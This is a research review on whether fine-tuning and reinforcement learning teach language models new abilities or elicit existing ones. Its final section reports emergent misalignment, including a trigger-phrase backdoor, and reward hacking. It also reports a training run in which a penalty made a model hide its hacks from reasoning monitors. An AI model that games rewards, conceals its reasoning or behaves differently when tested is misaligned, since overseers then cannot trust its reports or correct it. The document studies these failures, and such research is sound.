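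*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. The study also estimated how much information a given number of trainable parameters can absorb, and used the estimate to predict when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning.

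### Large datasets and forgetting

LoRA's limits matter more when a model has a lot to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 20 billion tokens of code or maths. Models trained with LoRA at the usual low ranks learned considerably less than fully fine-tuned ones. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of a typical LoRA, which suggests that this training did more than select skills the models already had.

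The researchers also measured forgetting, using tests of commonsense and science reasoning on which a higher score means that the model kept more of its earlier ability:

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Instruction tuning on code | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Further pretraining on maths | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Instruction tuning on maths | 0.559 | 0.567 |

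Models trained on code forgot much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but models trained on maths forgot only slightly less. The maths text for further pretraining was mostly English sentences, which may have helped the models keep their existing skills under both methods.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes the general lesson. It reproduced the earlier pattern when it used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When it varied the learning rate, it always found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. These comparisons included GPT-2, which is much older and smaller. Still, a comparison at only one learning rate per method can't show that LoRA is inherently better at preserving old skills.

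Forgetting can also be selective. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) trained image models on cars, flowers, aircraft and birds in turn. Lower-rank updates led to less forgetting, and the models tended to forget the original image categories closest to the new ones. An average over unrelated tests could miss this damage.

New facts are the clearest case of fine-tuning teaching a model something, because pretraining could not have supplied them. Teaching new facts can also erase old ones, as in Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiments. Gröger and colleagues trained models on new documents and compared them with models that had the document in the prompt. On one set of questions, LoRA achieved 61% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt, and the shift adapter achieved 56%. On a conversational set, they achieved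 only 17% and 13%.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Fine-tuning can also fail because the base model is fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though longer pretraining had improved the base model. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that the same update does more damage.

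This seems to conflict with Gan and Isola's finding that random changes often help large models. But they compared models of different sizes, while Springer and colleagues followed small models through longer training. The size of the update may matter too. When Gröger and colleagues adapted OLMo 2 7B with small updates, average accuracy rose from 0.65 at 449 billion tokens to 0.72 at 3.9 trillion, with no sign of harm.

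A later checkpoint that does worse after fine-tuning may therefore contain at least as much knowledge as an earlier one. Researchers who compare checkpoints by fine-tuning them should choose the learning rate separately for each and also report the scores before fine-tuning.

### Changes to existing circuits

All these methods treat the fine-tuned model more or less as a black box. Another approach is to find the circuit for a skill in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and compare the circuits. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so an attention head in one model usually has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can then patch activations from one model into the other to see which components account for the improvement.

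In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared how Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it, including one trained on arithmetic, keep track of objects in boxes. After reading that the apple is in Box F and the key is in Box Q, a model has to say what Box F contains. The fine-tuned models largely used the circuit that Llama-7B already had, and they did better mainly because parts of it handled information about position more accurately.

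In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models trained on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how a model used its underlying capabilities, and rarely changed the capabilities themselves. Even when a model seemed to have lost a skill, a little further training on a related task brought it back.

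Some of the forgetting that other studies measure may be of this kind. One way to check is to retrain the model on a few examples of the lost skill. If it improves on new cases much faster than a model that never had the skill, fine-tuning probably hid the skill instead of erasing it.

Neither study rules out that fine-tuning can build a new circuit. Both looked at skills the models already had to some degree, and brief fine-tuning is unlikely to replace a mechanism that already works. A harder test would fine-tune a model on a rule that probes can't find in the base model, such as the vowel rule, with enough data for the model to learn it.

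### Controls for a fine-tuning claim

Several controls can help decide whether fine-tuning taught a capability or elicited it:

- **A format-only baseline.** Fine-tune a second copy of the model on examples with the same layout and answer style but unrelated content. If the law model rises from 50% to 73% and this copy reaches 65%, only eight points are left to explain. It also helps to rescore the original answers with a more lenient marking program, as Gan and Isola's results show.
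- **Held-out rules and items.** Leave out whole entries, rules or combinations, as well as new wordings of the training questions. Success only on the trained entries of an arbitrary table means that the model stored them. Success on new cases after a few examples points to elicitation. If it takes thousands of examples, and a probe finds nothing in the base model, teaching is more likely.
- **Base-model sampling.** Ask the base model each question many times. If it answers correctly 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 answers will be right, so the skill was present but unreliable. This works only for open-ended questions, because 50 random guesses will almost always include the right option on a multiple-choice test. The scores also need checking. Gan and Isola label one baseline as the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter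 model on GSM8K it is 65.4%, below the 69.1% they report for a majority vote. A majority can't be right unless at least one answer is, so that baseline is probably not a true upper limit.
- **More than one way of eliciting the skill.** Gröger and colleagues tried steering models with vectors extracted from their internal states, without training. For writing in French, the best of these scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no improvement, while a trained vector scored 0.43. If a researcher had tried only the extracted vectors, French would have looked like something fine-tuning had to teach.

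## Testing whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at maths and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns only from its own attempts, so it isn't obvious where a new ability could come from. Training may simply make the model more likely to give right answers that it already gave occasionally. Researchers mainly test this by letting the base model try each problem hundreds of times and checking whether the trained model solves any that the base model never does.

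### One update of RLVR

Suppose a training problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with 820, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two answers are right.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.433). Each right answer gets an "advantage" of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.
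4. Gradient descent makes every token in the right answers more probable, in proportion to 1.73, and every token in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to 0.58. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability.
5. The updated model writes answers to the next problems.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces a careless step in a right answer as much as the good steps around it. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that models trained with standard RLVR therefore learn nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning.

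### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem. After RLVR, it has a 60% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest:

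| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, since most people want one good answer. But when both models get more than about 80 attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems. Training has made the model more reliable on most problems, but it can no longer solve the rest.

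If training had added abilities without removing any, the trained model's curve would stay above the base model's even at large k. But a lower average doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model that learned to solve ten new problems and lost the ability to solve twenty others would still score below its base model. Researchers therefore need to compare which problems each model solves.

### Base models that catch up

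*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. The maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

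On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a separate run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. The trained models also wrote less varied answers, but this didn't fully explain why they solved a smaller share of problems over many attempts, because raising the randomness of their output to match the base model's didn't close the gap.

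Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found similar results with newer models on 120 AIME problems. The trained 8-billion-parameter model led 28.3% to 19.8% at k = 1 but trailed 66.8% to 68.3% at k = 256.

One objection is that the base model reaches some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Base models may also benefit more from guessing than RLVR-trained models, because their answers vary more. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests of a smaller model, 16 attempts at a problem produced an average of 9.4 different final answers before RLVR and 8.0 after.

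To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Luck therefore explains some successes on the hardest problems, but not the whole pattern. The same crossover appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

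The claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model has weaker support. Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives those answers higher probability. It was about as low as for the base model's more typical answers, but they tested only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely but decisive ones. For example, if ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution each have a 1% chance under the base model, they raise the perplexity by less than 5%, but the base model has only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing all ten.

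Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result from RLVR. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model on pass@k at every k tested. Its extra reasoning came from the stronger model, whereas on-policy RLVR trains a model only on its own outputs.

### Problems that base models don't reach

Other researchers argue that Yue and colleagues' training was too short or their problems too familiar. In ProRL, a 2025 paper, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that models given prolonged reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

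In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn to combine skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters and taught a model each function by next-token prediction. They then used RLVR to train the model on combinations of these functions. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then g(f("ab")) is "baba".

The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer chains of functions than it had seen in RL training. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k comparisons show no new skills mainly when the base model already does well with repeated attempts.

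The main complication is that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which had probably seen many nested functions in code. Their invented functions rule out memorised answers, but RL may still have amplified a general tendency to combine functions that the model learned in pretraining, rather than created a new one.

Later experiments suggest that RL can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if the model already has some of that ability. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. If fine-tuning had included two-part chains, RL extended the ability to chains of three to five parts. If it had included only single problems, RL gave no improvement, even though the model knew all the parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy with RL alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. After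 a warm-up on worked combinations, accuracy was about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half the total training tokens.

These results conflict with a simple reading of Yuan and colleagues' work, but they fit how GRPO works, because it has no successes to reinforce if a model never gets a chain right. Yuan and colleagues' model may have succeeded on simple combinations often enough to start learning.

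Training on combined problems also helps models solve longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding problems that join two maths questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the models could occasionally solve such problems before this training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills alone may not be enough for a model to combine them.

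How well RL-trained models combine skills depends on the structure of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. RL-trained models generalised to problems with more numbers and to expressions with new structures. They mastered balanced expressions such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones, and stayed unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)).

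RL does worse when a problem needs a different kind of strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69% accuracy on separate maths skills after RL, but mostly failed when a solution required two of them together. On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported better results for combining skills in code, perhaps because a program can join separate modules without needing new steps. But its 4-billion-parameter model also stayed near zero on simulations with qualitatively new behaviour.

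### Better steps can make longer solutions possible

A model might also solve problems it used to fail almost every time just by making fewer mistakes on the kinds of steps it could already do. The success rates of independent steps multiply, so raising the rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 17%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented algebraic systems. In one, each element is three letters for the positions of three rotors, and combining two elements adds the positions, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. They used RLVR to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on expressions with only one operation, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

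Before training, the models failed some expressions in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these expressions at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Multiplying a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole expressions fairly well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

Training also made Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations they had mastered, even as they improved greatly on ones they had been bad at. Qwen models lost less accuracy. GRPO rewards average success, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh a loss on a few others. This is one possible cause of the crossover that Yue and colleagues saw.

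Training on single steps was enough here, but Yuan and colleagues found that it didn't teach a model to combine string functions. The results probably differ because the tasks demanded different things. Working through an algebraic expression one operation at a time is much like adding a list of numbers, which instruction-tuned models already know how to do, so they were limited mainly by their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' model seems to have lacked a reliable way to chain the functions.

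### Controlling pretraining as well

To separate what RL adds from what pretraining left, two groups trained models from scratch on data they had generated themselves.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depended on which, and presented it as a story about, say, animals in a zoo. They marked an answer correct only if every step matched the diagram, so lucky guesses did not count.

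They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model was already close to the maximum with 128 attempts, so there was little left to gain.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. The base model sometimes solved the 11-to-14 group and almost never solved the longer one.
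- Training on problems that were too easy or too hard lost this benefit.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the "edge of competence". They argue that it explains why studies disagree, since those that found a new ability used problems just beyond what the base model could solve, while the others used familiar kinds of problem.

This explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the smaller base model failed to solve 38% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, so there was plenty of room to improve. They also trained on a large set of competition problems rather than easy ones, but RL still didn't raise coverage at k = 256.

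Another experiment tested whether RL could transfer reasoning to a new kind of story. The pretraining data contained hard problems with one kind of story and only two-operation problems with the other. RL failed to transfer the skill when the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. Although 1% is a small share, it is still about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

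For the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied individual steps. They invented a language of 20 symbols in which each symbol can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into the symbol. For example, if b expands to dff, then dff contracts to b. They pretrained a transformer on random chains of these steps, then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. The model earned a reward for reaching the target, even if some steps were illegal.

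At difficulty 1, a solution made of single steps just fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more step than the level below it. The researchers gave the pretrained model up to 1,024 attempts at 16 problems per level:

| Difficulty | Solved in 64 attempts | Solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 and 5 | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. It did this with legal shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in pretraining. Some shortcuts combined sequential contractions. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could go straight from bae to a. The model also learned to make independent contractions at the same time. Sequential shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and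 by the end of training, most uses of them repeated shortcuts the model had found earlier.

Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains the model on its own successful answers and discards the failures. It improved the model faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off. The resulting model produced many shortcuts, but most were illegal. GRPO also learns from failures, which helps to explain the difference. Suppose two of eight answers succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and five failures. GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58, so the step's total is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and it becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning makes the step more likely because it trains on the success that contains it and ignores the five failures.

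Pretraining still determined whether the shortcuts appeared. They emerged sooner when the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive contractions. A model trained on as many contractions overall, but more often in isolation, didn't develop the shortcuts to the same extent. RL seems to have compressed procedures that the model had started to learn during pretraining.

With a higher length limit, the pretrained model might have solved some hard problems one step at a time. So the experiment shows that RL can create new shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model couldn't solve the problems without them.

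Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after fine-tuning it on single steps. At four levels that required shortcuts, the model further trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The model that was only fine-tuned rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The GRPO-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits, so it had learned more than a list of rewarded strings.

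### What changes when the model writes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the smallest change in a base model's behaviour that would reproduce the gain from RL. They had Qwen3-4B's base model write solutions to the 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained version's choice whenever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened for about 4% of tokens.

| Method | Right on one attempt | Right within 16 attempts |
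|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Borrowing these tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", which alone accounted for 35% of the gain, probably because it leads into a more careful style of writing. Most of the rest came from later choices. About three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording rather than visible signs of reflection such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by rule made the model much worse, so the timing of such words seems to matter.

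Zhang, Lu and colleagues sharpened the base model's distribution directly, without any training. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL on an easier maths test, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The result counts against the simplest version of the view that RL only sharpens what the base model already prefers.

But 4% of a typical 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The experiment shows where the trained model contributes, but not that the base model could have made the same choices without help. The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so a system can use the trained model's useful decisions without losing as much variety.

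Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced the circuits that models used on maths problems before and after training, and looked for attention heads that appeared only afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning added many new heads, most of which stayed. GRPO added few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that RL mostly adjusts existing pathways.

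The evidence that the new heads are responsible for the reasoning is mixed. Switching them off lowered a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's 2024 AIME score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The researchers also traced each model's circuit using answers in that model's own style, so some of the new heads may reflect the style instead of the ability.

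Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what RL has changed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer's probability hardly changed, the missing reasoning had little influence. RLVR improved accuracy, but the reasoning became less influential on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The reasoning reliably became more influential only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

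### What "new" has to mean

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any solution before RL. If "new" means that the base model had no chance of writing the solution, RL never adds anything new. The question is only useful with a limit on how many attempts the model gets.

The limit on attempts can determine whether a problem counts as beyond the base model. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. A model that solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all 1,024. Wang, Li and colleagues would usually count this problem as beyond the base model, while 1,024 attempts would usually show that the model can solve it.

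Researchers who claim that reinforcement learning added a new ability should therefore report the number of attempts, the length limit, the prompt and how they checked answers. They should also give the base model the prompt that suits it best, because a poor one would weaken the evidence that the ability is new. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, which makes it more impressive that those models caught up with the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

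| Meaning of "new" | Does RL add it? | When |
|---|---|---|
| The base model had no chance of producing the answer | No | Every possible answer already has some probability |
| The model becomes reliable on problems it sometimes solved | Yes | Routinely, though it may lose other problems |
| The model solves problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts | Sometimes | The base model has the parts, and some training problems are just within its reach |
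| The model invents a strategy that doesn't build on known parts | Little evidence so far | Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests |

The controlled studies used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the last row doesn't set a limit for much larger models or longer training. The limit can also move during training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. The model would then start occasionally solving problems that once gave no reward, and could learn from those successes.

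## Tracing traits that training was not meant to produce

When developers adapt a model to give it a skill or a manner, the model often acquires other tendencies too. A trait here is any tendency that appears in a measurable share of a model's answers, such as flattering the user or cheating on tests. Researchers can trace a trait with much the same methods as a capability, but because developers didn't intend the trait, there may be no test for it until it has caused trouble.

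### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight questions the group selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for dictators and plans to dominate humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions the group fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

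*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a benign educational purpose, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming someone who trusted it.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so it would have seemed safe to anyone who tested it without the trigger.

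Models with emergent misalignment give harmful answers to harmless questions. This differs from a loss of refusals, which makes a model help with harmful requests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including LoRA with a single rank-1 adapter.

### A shared direction or persona

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during pretraining. A person who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too. If the model already has internal features for such a writer, training can easily make the insecure code more probable by strengthening them, and the same features then affect its other answers. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a similar process in reinforcement learning, where training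 reinforces the features that simulate a persona along with the rewarded output.

Intervention experiments support this explanation well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The feature that best controlled the misalignment responded to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model's internal state produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's internal state reduced them. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its original behaviour, which suggests that the first fine-tuning had changed which persona the model used without erasing the better one.

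Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether different training sets produce the same change. They took the average difference between a model's internal states during misaligned and aligned answers, then removed that direction from models fine-tuned on other data. Misaligned behaviour fell sharply in those models too. This is better evidence of a shared change than similar directions would be, because Gröger and colleagues found that even a LoRA with random weights moves most internal states in similar directions.

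A shared direction does not explain why gradient descent finds a general solution rather than a narrower one, such as "write bad code and otherwise behave normally". *Follow the Gradient* reports a 2026 finding that the general solution has a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The narrow solution exists, but training is less likely to reach it.

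A single persona may not explain all misaligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations. Its benchmark therefore measures eight misaligned behaviours separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also reports capability and coherence, since a damaged model can give alarming answers simply because it is incoherent.

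*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training. To test this, it compares the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the instruction-tuned version and one trained on insecure code. If erosion fully explains the misalignment, training on insecure code should make the model more like the base model. The educational control is evidence against the simplest version of this account, because training on the same code should erode alignment about as much whatever the user had asked for. Erosion could still contribute, since weaker alignment would make it easier for the model to adopt a bad persona. The evidence for the competing accounts comes from different models, data and training methods, so the published results don't settle which is right.

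The persona account may also fit short fine-tuning better than long reinforcement learning (RL). *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* objects that enough RL can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful. If RL only chose among human-like characters, the reasoning should have stayed broadly human-like.

### How a trait spreads with reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a trait more common even if no one shows the model an example of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically across RL pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits spread,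 so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

An older formula from biology, the Price equation, is not TSD's own equation but shows what measuring such a pressure can involve. As *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) explains, it splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + T

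Here z is an individual's trait value and w is its relative fitness. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. T, for transmission, covers systematic differences between ancestors and descendants, such as mutations.

To apply this to RL, treat a model's possible answers as the population. Suppose that each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus the average reward, with step size η. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection part is then

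η × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of answers that have the trait.

For example, suppose that 20% of a model's answers open with a confident claim. These answers are correct 60% of the time, and the others 40%, because the model tends to sound confident when it has found a good method. The reward program checks only the final answer. With η = 1, the first update raises the share of confident openings by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 3.2 percentage points. If the gap in accuracy stays at 20 points, the share passes 80% after 14 updates, even though the program never rewards confidence directly.

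The assumption of a steady gap is sometimes reasonable. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed fairly stable during RL, while training changed how often the model used each pattern.

It is easy to calculate the wrong covariance by pooling answers to different problems, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. Suppose a model opens confidently in 90% of its answers to an easy problem and 10% of its answers to a hard one. It gets the easy problem right 80% of the time and the hard one 20%, whether or not it opens confidently. If equal numbers of answers to each problem are pooled, the confident ones are right 74% of the time and the others 26%. Within each problem, however, confidence makes no difference to accuracy, so the expected selection pressure on it is zero despite the 48-point gap in the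 pooled data. Evolutionary researchers deal with a similar problem by splitting the covariance into between-group and within-group parts.

The simple formula also leaves out the model's shared weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a related equation for RLVR, in which the change in an answer's probability is its current probability times a sum over all the other answers, plus noise. Each term depends on how much training on one answer affects the other. An update on one problem can therefore spread a trait to problems where that trait isn't rewarded. *Follow the Gradient* tests for a similar link in emergent misalignment by checking whether gradients from insecure-code examples align with gradients from the harmful answers that appear later.

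*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a real example of traits changing with reward. It used RL to train Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas, which a system then carried out and scored. Longer thinking tended to produce more complicated ideas that failed to run, so the model came to think less. The model also converged on two simple ideas for improving a small language model. These ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. The average reward rose, but the best results didn't improve.

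### A penalty that hid the behaviour

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a task without solving it in the intended way, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases. Developers sometimes penalise it during RL. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which such a penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

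| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have reported a large improvement, but judging by the solutions, hacking had become more common.

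If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks with some mention fell only from 89 to 80. That small drop can't account for most of the 61% fall, so the rest must have another cause, such as briefer discussion of each hack.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run wasn't part of any production model, and the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

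The selection formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60% of answers are honest, 30% are hacks that the model discusses and 10% are silent hacks. Honest answers receive an average reward of 0.4, silent hacks receive 1, and discussed hacks receive 0.2 after the penalty. After two updates with η = 1, discussed hacks fall from 30% to 18%, but silent hacks rise from 10% to 25%. The total share of hacks rises from 40% to 43% because the penalty selected against discussing hacks, while silent hacks still received the highest reward.

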